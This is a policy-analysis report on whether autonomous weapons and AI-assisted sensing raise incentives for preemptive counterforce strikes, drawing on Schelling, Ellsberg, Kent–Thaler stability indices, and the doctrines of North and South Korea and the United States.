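# Preemptive Counterforce, Autonomous Weapons and Crisis Instability

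## Counterforce, preemption and autonomous weapons explained

Counterforce targeting means aiming at an enemy's nuclear weapons, their launchers and the command system that controls them, while countervalue targeting means aiming at cities and industry. The same warhead is a counterforce weapon when aimed at a missile silo in Siberia and a countervalue weapon when aimed at Moscow, although Moscow also has command bunkers, so the two categories can overlap. Non-nuclear weapons can also be used for counterforce, such as an accurate conventional missile or a drone that reaches a parked bomber, which is why autonomous weapons are relevant to nuclear war.

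A state launches a preemptive strike when it believes the enemy is about to attack. It launches a preventive strike to stop a threat that may arise later, when no enemy attack seems imminent. In June 1967, after weeks of Egyptian mobilisation, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground and justified this as preemption, though historians still argue over whether Egypt was about to attack. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, which was not yet running, was a preventive strike.

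Writers on nuclear strategy often use "preventive" and "preemptive" interchangeably. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Horowitz (2026) describes a stable relationship as one without pressure for a "preventive" strike and, two sentences later, for a "preemptive" strike. The distinction matters because a leader who does not want war may still preempt only because they believe the other side is about to fire.

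### Why striking first usually does not pay

Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. Britain has kept at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times since 1969 so that an enemy that destroyed every British base would still face the missiles on that submarine. Planners have to guess how much damage enemy leaders would find unacceptable, and they have never agreed on a number.

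Damage limitation is the attempt to reduce that retaliation by destroying the enemy's nuclear forces first or intercepting what they launch. Suppose a state faces 100 enemy warheads, destroys 80 on the ground and shoots down half of the remaining 20. Ten still arrive, and they could devastate ten cities. Damage limitation can therefore be a real military aim and still fall far short of safety. But the enemy cannot tell a force built to limit damage from one built to disarm it.

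Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by attacking first, even when war seems close. The weapons each side has can upset it. Suppose two states each have 100 missiles in silos, each missile carries one warhead, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. Whoever strikes first uses all 100 missiles to destroy 50 silos and has none left, while the other side still has 50. If each missile carries ten warheads instead, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep 80. Neither side has more missiles than before, but whoever fires first now wins. Both governments can work this out, so each has a reason to strike first.

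The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer cite missiles of this sort as a prominent Cold War example of a new weapon that worsened crisis instability. Their paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), also quotes a 1985 definition from the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised the US Congress on technology. The office defined a weapon as destabilising if it would give a government in a crisis a markedly stronger reason to use nuclear weapons first, above all if it pushes that government to fire before it can check the facts and think through its choices. A weapon could therefore be dangerous because it rushes decisions, even if it leaves the balance of missiles unchanged.

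### The parts of a nuclear force

The larger nuclear powers spread their weapons over several kinds of launcher, each protected in a different way, so that no single method of attack can destroy them all.

**Silos** are underground concrete tubes, each holding one missile. Satellites photographed them long ago and they cannot move, so an attacker knows exactly where to aim. Their hardness protects them, because only an accurate and powerful weapon can destroy one, and so does their number. The United States spreads about 400 missiles over 450 silos. A state can also protect silo missiles by launch on warning, which means firing them after sensors detect an incoming attack but before it lands. Altmann and Sauer put the time available at 10 to 30 minutes. This saves the missiles, but the decision to fire them depends entirely on the sensors being right.

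**Mobile launchers** are vehicles that carry, raise and fire a missile. They are soft targets, so a conventional munition that would barely damage a silo door can wreck one. They survive by moving and by hiding in forests, tunnels or ordinary traffic, so the attacker's main problem is finding them.

**Bombers** on the ground are as vulnerable to blast as mobile launchers and far easier to find, because they need long runways. They can survive by taking off in time or by scattering to more airfields than the enemy can cover. Both require warning and crews on alert, and the United States took its bombers off day-to-day alert in 1991. Unlike missiles, bombers can be called back after they take off.

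**Ballistic-missile submarines** survive by staying hidden at sea. A submarine in port is a large, stationary and well-photographed target, so only those already on patrol can be counted on for a second strike.

**The command system** consists of the leaders who can order a launch, the radars and satellites that warn them, and the links that carry their orders. A force that cannot receive orders is unusable for at least some hours, even if its missiles are intact. States protect the system with bunkers, spare communication links and airborne command posts. Some may also rely on pre-delegation, which authorizes lower-level commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances.

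Conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment. A satellite that warns of nuclear missiles may also track conventional ones. An airborne warning aircraft, which carries a large radar to spot attackers at long range, directs the conventional air battle and may also be the first to detect a strike on a nuclear base. This sharing of sensors, bases or communications is called entanglement. It is dangerous because an attack on conventional forces also threatens nuclear forces, whatever the attacker intended. Anti-satellite weapons, meaning anything that destroys, disables or interferes with a satellite, pose this danger most acutely.

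As a rough first guide, autonomy might matter for targets that are protected by hiding, such as mobile launchers and submarines, or by reacting in time, such as bombers and command systems. Better software could in principle erode both kinds of protection, but it does not weaken the concrete around a silo.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon system. The usual starting point is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which defines it as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target here means identifying it for attack. The Congressional Research Service (2026), the US Congress's research arm, points out that the directive's categories depend on the human operator's role and not on how advanced the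 technology is, so even a simple weapon can qualify as autonomous.

The directive's text dates from January 2023 and may change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 required the secretary of defense to issue an update within 90 days. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December.

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what an operator has selected. The software may track targets, rank them, time the shot and guide the missile, so long as a person chose the target. The operator may choose a group, but it must be a particular group, such as a specific formation of tanks rather than any tank of a given model. This requirement matters a good deal for counterforce, where a munition is semi-autonomous if a commander sends it after one launcher that an analyst has just located,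 but autonomous if the commander sends it to search a valley for any launcher of a given type, even though a person chose the valley, the type and the hour.

Three kinds of system that fire without a fresh human decision tend to end up under one label.

Automatic defences are the oldest of these systems. Guns and interceptors on ships, trailers and fixed sites have long been able to identify, track and shoot at incoming missiles or mortar shells by themselves, because people react too slowly. Altmann and Sauer call these "automatic" and reserve "autonomous" for weapons that roam open, unstructured surroundings for long periods and attack many sorts of target, though they admit that the distinction is not sharp. The US directive does not make this distinction, so under it a ship's gun that picks its own targets is an autonomous weapon, while Altmann and Sauer regard it only as a precursor.

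Supervised systems also select and attack targets by themselves, but a person watches and can stop them before the damage becomes unacceptable. Many automatic defences work this way. The directive exempts supervised systems from its senior review when they defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack and shoot only at objects, not people. It does not forbid an autonomous weapon built to hunt launchers on enemy territory, but the exemption would not cover such a weapon, so senior officials would have to approve it before development and again before fielding.

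Systems that search for and attack targets on their own have been the rarest. A narrow version, the Israeli Harpy, is decades old. It is a loitering munition (an expendable armed drone that circles an area before diving on a target) that homes in on radar signals. Systems that recognise people or vehicles by sight are newer. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut in Ukraine about two years earlier, in which ten drones killed at least two soldiers with no human choosing the targets. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described it this way: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead".

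The task described in that quotation was also easy, because software hardly has to discriminate if everything in a field is a legitimate target. To find a mobile launcher, it would have to distinguish the launcher from a timber lorry or a plywood decoy, over a much larger area and probably under trees. The Bakhmut attack is good evidence that a person is no longer needed between finding a target and killing it, but weak evidence that autonomous weapons could find hidden nuclear forces.

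### Which decision has passed to software?

Much of what people call autonomous in this debate is not autonomous. In late November 2026 the Pentagon approved a mission for its planned Autonomous Warfare Command, promising "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" (quoted in Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Unmanned means only that nobody is on board, and a remote pilot may still be making every important decision. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely mix up even the more exact labels, such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

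The other large category is AI-assisted sensing, in which software sifts satellite images, radar returns or underwater sound and flags anything that looks like a launcher or a submarine. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons, so it excludes this software. CSIS would include much of it, arguing in its paper that the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system, and that definitions focused on the drone overlook it.

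For nuclear stability, CSIS is right about where to look, because a hidden launcher is vulnerable once it is found, and it makes little difference whether a pilot or a program flies the last kilometre. But calling the whole chain "autonomous" would make it harder to see who decides what. It is more useful to ask which decision in a given system has passed from a person to software.

| System | What software decides | What a person still decides |
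|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | How to hold course and height | Where to search, what to attack, when to fire |
| AI-assisted sensing | Which objects to show an analyst | Whether the object is a real target, and whether to attack |
| Homing missile fired at a chosen ship | How to steer to it | Which ship |
| Ship's missile defence in automatic mode | Which incoming missile to shoot, and when | When to switch the system on, and whether to stop it |
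| Munition that searches and attacks alone | Whether an object is a target, and whether to attack it | The area, the type of target and the moment of launch |

The sensing row may be the most important of the five, though it looks harmless. Analysts never see the data that the software filters out, and a president who is told that "all launchers are located" is relying on that filtering.

An enemy has trouble applying the test from outside. Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that *can* choose its own targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one that somebody *intends* to use only on targets a person has chosen. The same airframe might be either after a change of software or orders. A government that watches a rival deploy thousands of drones near its missile bases can count them but can't see how the rival intends to use them, so a cautious military will plan for the worse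 case.

### The claim

A disarming strike is a counterforce attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate effectively. Autonomy may make such a strike look more feasible to a state considering it and make the potential victim fear it more. Autonomy may also shorten the time leaders on both sides have to think.

Altmann and Sauer were among the early proponents of this argument, which has since been challenged. Horowitz notes that militaries have only begun to bring modern AI into nuclear systems, so there is not yet enough evidence to settle the matter. He thinks much depends on how confident a state is in its second-strike forces, because a state that doubts them has more reason to take dangerous risks with AI. He also observes that users of a new technology tend to overrate it early on. This matters because the claim is about how a strike looks. A strike that would fail can still tempt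 a leader who overrates the technology, and it can still frighten the other side.

To test the claim, this report starts with a way to measure the incentive to strike first, because "more dangerous" means little without one. It then covers doctrine, since a capability matters more in the hands of a state that plans to preempt. The next sections cover launchers and bombers on land, submarines at sea, and the warning aircraft, radars and satellites that would show a victim what was happening. Missile defence follows because it would have to intercept any missiles that survived the first strike. The combined effect can be assessed only after these parts. The report then examines speed and error, using the false alarms of the Cold War as the main record. The last two sections present a case study of India and Pakistan, neighbours with short missile flight times, and the remedies.

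## Measuring the incentive to strike first

Most attempts to measure this incentive go back to an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published 1960) imagines a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but either may shoot if he thinks the other is about to.

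Schelling worried that a temptation to strike first, too weak to start a nuclear war by itself, might grow as each side thought about what the other was thinking. He wanted to know whether this could happen to governments that calculate correctly or only to those that panic.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

His first idea was to list probabilities: the chance that the rival wants to attack anyway, the chance that it thinks we want to, the chance that it thinks we think it wants to, and so on. He dropped it because each probability has to be guessed separately, and the later ones can't be derived from the earlier ones.

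Schelling built a small game in which peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Both sides therefore prefer peace even to a successful surprise attack. He then gives each side some chance, known to both, of attacking when it should not, whether through irrationality, by mistake, or because it secretly prefers war.

If that chance is 20% on each side, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. If it is 80%, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The switch from waiting to attacking comes at 50%. If the chance is above 50% on only one side, both still attack, because the other side attacks in self-defence and the first, expecting this, attacks too.

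Below 50% the danger stays at its initial level, and above 50% war is certain. There is no spiral in which two governments that calculate well and know the same facts gradually frighten each other into war. This is nearly the opposite of what the burglar story suggests.

Schelling restores the spiral by assuming that governments may attack out of nervousness or, if they are calm, that their warning systems are unreliable. Such a system can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking aircraft. On a given budget, its operators can make one error less often only by making the other more often. A government that becomes more worried about a surprise attack will sensibly tell them to act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival sees the greater danger and does the same.

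A hypothetical example shows how much the risk of war depends on the strength of this reaction. Suppose each side's chance of attacking during a crisis is 5%, plus half the chance it sees of the other side attacking. Both chances settle at 10%. Without either side wanting war any more than before, they settle at 50% if each adds nine-tenths of the other's chance instead of half, and climb until war is certain if each adds all of it.

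### The threshold

A simpler version of the same problem gives analysts a rule they can use. A government must decide now whether to strike first or wait. If it strikes first, its losses from the war are F, whether or not the rival was about to attack. If it waits and the rival strikes, its losses are S, which is normally larger than F. If it waits and the rival does not strike, it loses nothing. The government estimates the probability that the rival will attack as p.

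Striking costs F for certain. Waiting costs S with probability p, so pS on average. Striking is the cheaper choice when pS is greater than F, that is, when

p > F/S

Schelling reaches the same rule in a footnote by comparing two errors. A side loses F if it attacks a rival who would have stayed quiet, and if it holds back and the rival attacks, it loses S − F more than it would have by striking first.

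If S is 100 and F is 80, the threshold is 0.8, and the government strikes first only if it is at least 80% sure that an attack is coming. If new weapons reduce F to 30, the threshold falls to 0.3, and being 30% sure is enough. Even if the leaders dislike war as much as before, they now need much less evidence to start one, and weak evidence is common in a crisis.

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, calls this threshold the "critical risk". Daniel Ellsberg was then an economist at RAND, the think tank that did much of the US Air Force's strategic analysis, and his paper helps explain how a fall in one side's threshold lowers the other's. A weapon that helps state A disarm state B reduces A's F. It also raises B's S, because B would now lose more of its retaliatory force if it waited. If B's F stays at 80 while its S rises from 100 to 130, its threshold drops from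 0.8 to about 0.62, even though B has bought no weapons and changed no plans. B also knows that A now needs less provocation to strike, so B's estimate of p rises too.

Ellsberg's example was a proposal to put American intermediate-range missiles at unprotected fixed sites in Europe. The missiles would add a lot to an American first strike but do little to blunt a well-planned Soviet attack, because the Soviet Union could destroy them first. Soviet leaders would therefore have had more to lose by waiting and more reason to expect an attack. Armed drones parked on open airfields within reach of a rival's launchers would be in much the same position. Ellsberg thought the interaction between the two sides' fears mattered most when both sides' thresholds for striking first were already low.

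The rule's weakest assumption is that a government loses nothing by waiting if no attack comes. Ellsberg lists cases where this fails, including losses in a limited war and uprisings at home. If the government would lose W even without an attack, the threshold becomes (F − W)/(S − W). With F at 80 and S at 100, raising W from 0 to 60 lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5. A state that is badly losing a conventional war therefore has a lower threshold for a nuclear strike than the same state with the same weapons in peacetime.

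### Kent and Thaler's index

In 1989 Glenn Kent, a retired US Air Force general, and David Thaler turned the comparison into a single score in RAND's *First-Strike Stability*. Kent explains the method and his reasons for it in his 2008 RAND memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*. He objected that American planners tested deterrence by comparing what the Soviet Union would suffer if it attacked to what it would suffer if it stayed at peace. He thought that in a deep enough crisis, Soviet and American leaders might instead compare striking first with striking second.

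The calculation starts with a hypothetical first strike, in which the attacker chooses targets that let it destroy the most enemy warheads for each warhead it uses: submarines in port, then bombers on the ground, then missiles in silos. Each side can then fire its remaining weapons at the other's "value", which for the Soviet Union included population, war industry, leadership and the forces it could send abroad. As more weapons are fired, damage rises steeply at first and then levels off as the best targets run out. Kent and Thaler estimated that 2,000 weapons would destroy about 80% of American value but only about 55% of Soviet value, which was more spread out.

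Each side's cost is the share of its own value that it loses, plus 0.3 times the share of the enemy's value that survives:

cost = own damage + 0.3 × (1 − enemy damage)

The 0.3 is Kent's judgement of how much leaders care about hurting the enemy compared with sparing themselves, and anyone who disagrees can change it. Each side has one cost for striking first and another for striking second, and its F/S is the first cost divided by the second. The index is the American ratio multiplied by the Soviet one. A score of 1 means that neither side gains by striking first, and a score of 0 means that at least one side could strike first at no cost.

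For two identical states, if going first cuts a state's own damage only from 80% to 70%, its cost is 0.76 when it goes first and 0.89 when it goes second. The ratio of these costs is 0.85, and the index is 0.73. If going first instead cuts the damage from 90% to 20%, the costs are 0.23 and 1.14, the ratio is 0.20 and the index is 0.04.

Some of the results upset people. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) had already found that American and Soviet forces were reasonably stable and that merely cutting their numbers could make things worse, because the type of weapon and its basing matter more than the total. Kent adds that sending submarines to sea and putting bombers on alert early in a crisis should count as stabilising, although most people see it as a step towards war. Even some cheating on arms treaties could help, since an enemy cannot target missiles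 it can't locate, but he and his colleagues chose not to publicise that result. When *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990) added missile defences to the calculation, the score generally fell.

Multiplying the ratios loses information. If two states both have thresholds of 0.3, the product is 0.09, the same as for a pair with thresholds of 0.9 and 0.1. But in the second pair, one government would strike first if it saw a one-in-ten chance of being attacked. An analyst should look at both ratios before the product, and should use the product mainly to compare one set of forces with another, as Kent did.

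Kent also deliberately left out stress, ambiguous information and misread intentions, because he didn't believe anyone could quantify them. In the terms used above, the index covers F/S but not p. That is a serious gap for autonomous weapons, because much of their danger may come from what they lead the other side to believe. Still, the narrower idea of first-strike stability had some success in diplomacy. *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) says that when Washington and Moscow first agreed on a use of "strategic stability", in 1990, it was closely tied to first-strike stability.

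### Forty launchers

Suppose a state has 40 mobile launchers with one warhead each, and no other nuclear weapons. An attacker finds each launcher with probability f and destroys each one it finds with probability k. Each launcher's chance of destruction is then fk, so on average 40(1 − fk) survive.

If a defender has 40 launchers, an attacker that finds half of them and destroys 80% of those it finds (f = 0.5, k = 0.8) leaves an average of 24. If f and k are both 0.9, an average of 7.6 survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.81^40, which is about 0.02%, or one in 4,600. For an even chance of destroying all 40, f and k would each have to be above 99% if they were equal.

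Calculating the threshold requires converting surviving warheads into expected losses for the attacker. This calculation assumes that every surviving launcher fires, that no missile defence intervenes, and that each warhead destroys a tenth of the attacker's remaining value, so that damage flattens out as it does in Kent's work. All 40 warheads would then destroy 98.5% of the attacker's value, so S can be rounded to 100. The attacker's expected loss is 92 in the first case (24 survivors) and 54 in the second, which lowers the threshold from 0.92 to 0.54. The number of surviving warheads falls by more than two-thirds between the two cases, but the threshold falls by only about two-fifths because the first few warheads to arrive do so much of the damage.

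The calculations so far assume that the attack on each of the 40 launchers succeeds or fails independently, but real failures tend to come in groups. Bad weather hides every launcher in a province, and a decoy that fools one copy of a recognition program will probably fool every copy. The table keeps f and k at 0.9 and varies only which failures occur together.

| What fails together | Average survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that all 40 survive | Attacker's expected loss, out of 100 |
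|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; each launcher's fate is separate | 7.6 | 0.02% | Practically nil | 54 |
| The search, which finds all 40 or none | 7.6 | 1.3% | 10% | 40 |
| The search, and also the munitions, which all work or all fail | 7.6 | 81% | 19% | 19 |

The average is the same in every row, so a president briefed only on the average would not learn that the chance of a perfect strike ranges from one in thousands to four in five. The incentive to strike also depends on the leader's attitude to risk, which these figures don't determine. A leader who goes by expected value would strike at a suspicion of about 0.5 in the first row and 0.2 in the last. A cautious leader would give more weight to the 19% chance, in the last row, of facing every warhead the enemy owns.

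Grouped failures also reduce the benefit of buying more munitions. Sending a second munition after each launcher raises k from 0.9 to 0.99 if misses are independent, but doesn't help if all the munitions miss for the same reason. An attacker has trouble learning which is the case because its figures come from exercises against its own vehicles and decoys of its own design. The 0.9 estimate may therefore also be wrong for all 40 launchers at once.

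### Where autonomy enters

Software can change every one of these quantities. AI-assisted sensing and drones that stay overhead for many hours would mainly raise f. A munition that can search again for a target that has moved would raise k. Putting the same program in every munition moves the attacker down the table, towards strikes that succeed or fail as a whole. If f and k rise, the attacker's F falls and the defender's S rises.

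The effect on p is harder to estimate and may be larger. If both sides overrate a weapon, it raises the defender's p as much as an effective weapon would, and the attacker acts on a mistaken estimate of F.

Altmann and Sauer argue that autonomous weapons strengthen the incentive for deliberate attack, in addition to the risk that opposing swarms might react to each other and escalate by accident. Unmanned weapons, they say, keep the attacker's soldiers out of danger, which lowers the political risk of attacking, especially for a democracy. Small drones can be cheap enough to be expendable, and a swarm is hard to stop because it can come from many directions at once. Their main example is Perdix, a swarm of 103 micro-drones that the Pentagon demonstrated in October 2016. Drones of that size carry a few hundred grams at most, but Altmann and Sauer think this is enough to threaten leaders and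 sensitive military equipment. They acknowledge that none of these factors is new and that states don't necessarily use a weapon more because it is cheap, but they argue that the combination rewards whoever attacks first.

The three factors affect F to very different degrees. Low casualties hardly count in a nuclear first strike, because a government that expects to lose several cities will not change its mind over the lives of fifty aircrew. They matter earlier, when a government decides whether to use force at all, and a limited war that goes badly raises W. Low cost allows a government to buy more drones, which can search more ground and try more often, though the table shows that larger numbers help little against a shared failure. Only swarming directly affects k, and only against soft targets such as mobile launchers.

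Altmann and Sauer admit that an attacker might have little confidence in a disarming strike of this kind, but reply that the mere possibility would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous. This is an argument about p, and probably their best one. They are less convincing when they suggest that the escalation they describe needs autonomous weapons on both sides. That is clearly true of swarms that set each other off, but not of the threshold. If only A can hunt launchers, B's S still rises and B has more reason to fire early.

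### Preemptive wars are rare

The political scientist Dan Reiter raised the most difficult objection to this way of thinking in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995). He counted three wars that began as preemption among the wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and the Six-Day War of 1967. If the fear of being struck first were as dangerous as Schelling's model implies, there should be many more.

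The objection also applies outside nuclear strategy. Robert Jervis argued that war becomes more likely when technology makes attacking cheap and effective. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon 1997) calls his article one of the most influential in the field. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon also argues that scholars who point to preemptive motives have not explained a war until they say why two governments that both expected to suffer could not reach a deal.

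Bargaining theory offers an answer that fits Reiter's count. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* explains that because war is costly, there is normally a range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. A first-strike advantage eliminates that range only if it outweighs the costs of war, which it rarely does, but a smaller advantage still narrows it. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and war costs each of them 20. Each expects 30 from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each side at least 30. If whoever strikes first instead wins 65% of the time, each expects 45 from striking first, and only splits that give each side between 45 and 55 will keep the peace. Preemption is still not rational, but the range of acceptable settlements is a quarter as wide as before. If negotiations then fail because of pride or bad information,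 historians will attribute the war to something other than the first-strike advantage that narrowed the range.

So Reiter's count probably understates the damage that first-strike advantages do. It also weights all wars equally, even though one of his three preemptive wars is the First World War. Neither point is enough to support the strong claim that vulnerable weapons make war likely. For most crises his evidence supports a fairly low p, and an analyst who starts with a high p should have a reason for it.

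The record provides much less evidence about nuclear crises, because there have been so few. No state has ever launched a preemptive nuclear strike, but if there had been 20 serious nuclear crises, the absence of any such strike would still be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a probability of up to 14% in each crisis. Nuclear states have also spent heavily on submarines, mobile launchers and hardened silos so that an enemy would gain little by striking first. The absence of preemption is what one would expect if those investments worked, so it offers little reassurance about a technology that might undo them.

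Reiter's own explanation emphasizes politics: a government that fires first may lose allies and sympathy that it badly needs. Israel's decision in October 1973 supports this. On the morning of the 6th, its leaders knew that Egypt and Syria would attack that day, and the chief of staff asked for an air strike. Golda Meir, the prime minister, refused, largely because she expected to need American help and doubted that it would come if Israel had fired first. Her p was close to 1 and she still waited, so she must have judged F to be larger than S. A count of launchers and warheads would have left out this political damage entirely. The damage also varies a great deal between governments, and one that has told its public and its allies for years that it will strike first if it must has already suffered part of it.

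## Reading a state's doctrine for signs of preemption

South Korea has said for more than a decade that it may strike first. Its Kill Chain is a plan to detect North Korean preparations for a missile launch and destroy the launcher with conventional weapons before it fires. Few governments are this candid, so an analyst usually has to infer whether a state has a preemptive counterforce option. Such an option requires both the forces and a plan for using them.

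### Where the evidence comes from

Official doctrine is the easiest evidence to get, but governments write it for enemies and allies to read. In 1982 the Soviet Union promised never to use nuclear weapons first, yet Warsaw Pact papers that surfaced in East Germany after 1990 assumed early nuclear use. Doctrine can also sound more aggressive than the actual plans, because threats are easy to publish and may deter. Doctrine is most informative when it changes, since officials probably argued over the new wording.

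American doctrine is becoming harder to read. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* reports that the Pentagon does not plan to replace the public document in which past administrations set out their nuclear policy. The Pentagon is instead conducting a smaller review that it will not publish, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026).

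Leaders' statements matter because leaders are the ones who order a strike, but they also have elections to win. In January 2022 Yoon Suk-yeol, then a candidate for the South Korean presidency, said that a preemptive strike was the only way to stop a North Korean hypersonic missile. Some of that was surely campaigning, but North Korea's government still had to plan for his presidency.

The weapons a state buys are harder to fake than what it says. Yoon's successor, Lee Jae-myung, talks of peace with the North, but his government asked parliament for about 8.9 trillion won for Kill Chain and its sister programmes in 2026, roughly a fifth more than the year before. But most weapons have several uses, and a missile accurate enough to hit a launcher can also hit a bridge. One test is whether a force would still be useful after absorbing an attack. The American missiles that worried Ellsberg were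 at unprotected sites in Europe and were of much use only if they were fired first. Another test is how much a state spends on finding launchers, which it has no need to do if it means only to retaliate against cities. South Korea has put five military reconnaissance satellites into orbit since December 2023.

Exercises show whether units can do what a plan requires, but armed forces rehearse many things that no government intends to order. An attacker can also use an exercise as cover, as Russia did in Belarus in February 2022. A rival that treats every exercise as the start of a war will almost always be wrong, but ignoring them all could leave it unprepared for a real attack.

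All this evidence concerns what a state can and might do. But its rival applies the threshold rule using its own estimates of p and S, which may be wrong, so the analyst also needs to judge what the rival believes. That judgement needs different evidence, which comes from the rival's military journals, how much it spends on hiding its forces, and how early in a crisis it moves them.

### North and South Korea

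South Korean planners originally aimed for Kill Chain to destroy a launcher within 30 minutes of detecting it. North Korea's newer solid-fuel missiles need no fuelling at the launch site and may leave less time, which pushes Seoul to decide earlier and on weaker evidence. South Korea also has missile defences and a plan to kill the North's leaders in retaliation for a nuclear attack. Only Kill Chain is preemptive in stated doctrine, but it and the retaliation plan would use much the same missiles, so Pyongyang can't tell which plan a launch belongs to.

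When North Korea passed a new nuclear law in September 2022, Kim Jong Un named Kill Chain as a sign of a worsening situation, according to Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*. The law permits nuclear use if a nuclear or non-nuclear attack on the leadership or the nuclear command system has begun or seems imminent. If an attack endangers the command system, the law calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately". The strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance", a phrase quoted in the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. *DPRK's Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy*, from the South Korean diplomatic institute IFANS, concludes that weapons once meant as a last resort are now available for first use in a conventional war.

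"Automatically" could mean that a machine fires the missiles, or that officers do so under sealed orders, which is known as pre-delegation. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system combined the two. Sensors monitored for signs of a nuclear attack, but a small crew in a bunker made the final decision. Nobody outside North Korea knows which arrangement Kim has, if any. Korea Economic Institute's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War* expresses doubt that he would ever give up total control. Cole (2026), in *North Korea drops new constitution*, reports that the revised constitution Pyongyang put online in November 2026 strengthens Kim's personal authority over the nuclear forces.

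Exercises suggest that North Korea has put its stated procedures into practice. In April 2024 it announced a drill of a command system it calls the "nuclear trigger". Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, interprets its repeated mock nuclear strikes on South Korean airbases, ports and command posts as evidence of an advanced ability to authenticate orders and handle warheads in wartime. Han estimates the arsenal at 60 to 100 weapons. Drills can show that orders pass down the chain of command, but not what would happen if the leader were killed.

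The automatic clause might even make a crisis safer. If killing Kim no longer stops his missiles, Seoul gains less by trying, so its F rises. That would be true even if the clause were a bluff, provided Seoul believed it. But the word "danger" is a problem because it covers a command system that is still working. A jammed radio link could meet the condition, as could a raid on an air-defence bunker that happens to carry nuclear orders. Each Korea now has a published plan for what to do when it thinks the other is about to fire, which makes the pair one of the closest real-world matches for Schelling's householder and burglar.

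The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in late February 2026 may have made this worse. Pyongyang has not published its own lessons from the war, so what follows is outside analysts' inference. 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea’s Nuclear and Missile Forces* notes that Washington spent about a month moving ships and aircraft to the region before it attacked. North Korea already describes American reinforcements as possible preparation for war. It may now send its mobile launchers into the field as soon as reinforcements start to arrive, and it has more reason to attack before all the reinforcements are in place.

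38 North stresses the American and Israeli claims to have destroyed hundreds of Iran's launchers, while the Korea Economic Institute stresses that dispersal and tunnels kept the strikes from destroying them all. Either reading gives Kim a reason to disperse his launchers early. In South Korean satellite images, launchers leaving their tunnels would look very much like the launch preparations that Kill Chain is meant to stop.

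It is less certain what Kim will conclude about his own survival. Under American and South Korean doctrine, a nuclear attack "will result in the end of that regime". The defence analyst Bruce Bennett questions that threat in *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat* (2026), because Iran's system of government survived even though the United States hit about 1,000 targets on the first day and many senior figures died. That might reassure Kim. But the Korea Economic Institute points out that Iran had parallel institutions able to fight on after Ayatollah Khamenei's death, while North Korea has none, and it fears that the war will make Kim quicker to use nuclear weapons. The prediction about early dispersal is firmer than this one, because it follows from what Pyongyang already says about American exercises and requires no guess about Kim's state of mind. The Institute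 for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 19, 2026* (2026) reports that on August 14 North Korea denounced the annual US–South Korean exercise, which President Trump then ordered scaled down.

Neither Korea bans autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on them, with South Korea in favour and North Korea, Russia and Belarus against. South Korea has owned the radar-hunting Harpy for about 25 years. In a Kill Chain strike it would most likely attack the air-defence radars that protect the launchers, which does not require it to recognise a launcher. Software that sorts satellite images is more directly relevant to the mission, since finding and identifying the target takes much of the 30 minutes. North Korea does not appear to have published any policy on autonomy in weapons, though both institutes expect it to build many more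 attack drones.

### The United States and China

Acton and Panda (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*, write that US war plans include preemptive strikes on an enemy's nuclear forces, command system and political leaders for damage limitation. They think only Russia may share that aim, and they count seven other nuclear states that have not pursued counterforce capabilities. The US option is therefore known to exist, but it is unclear how far Washington still relies on it, and against whom.

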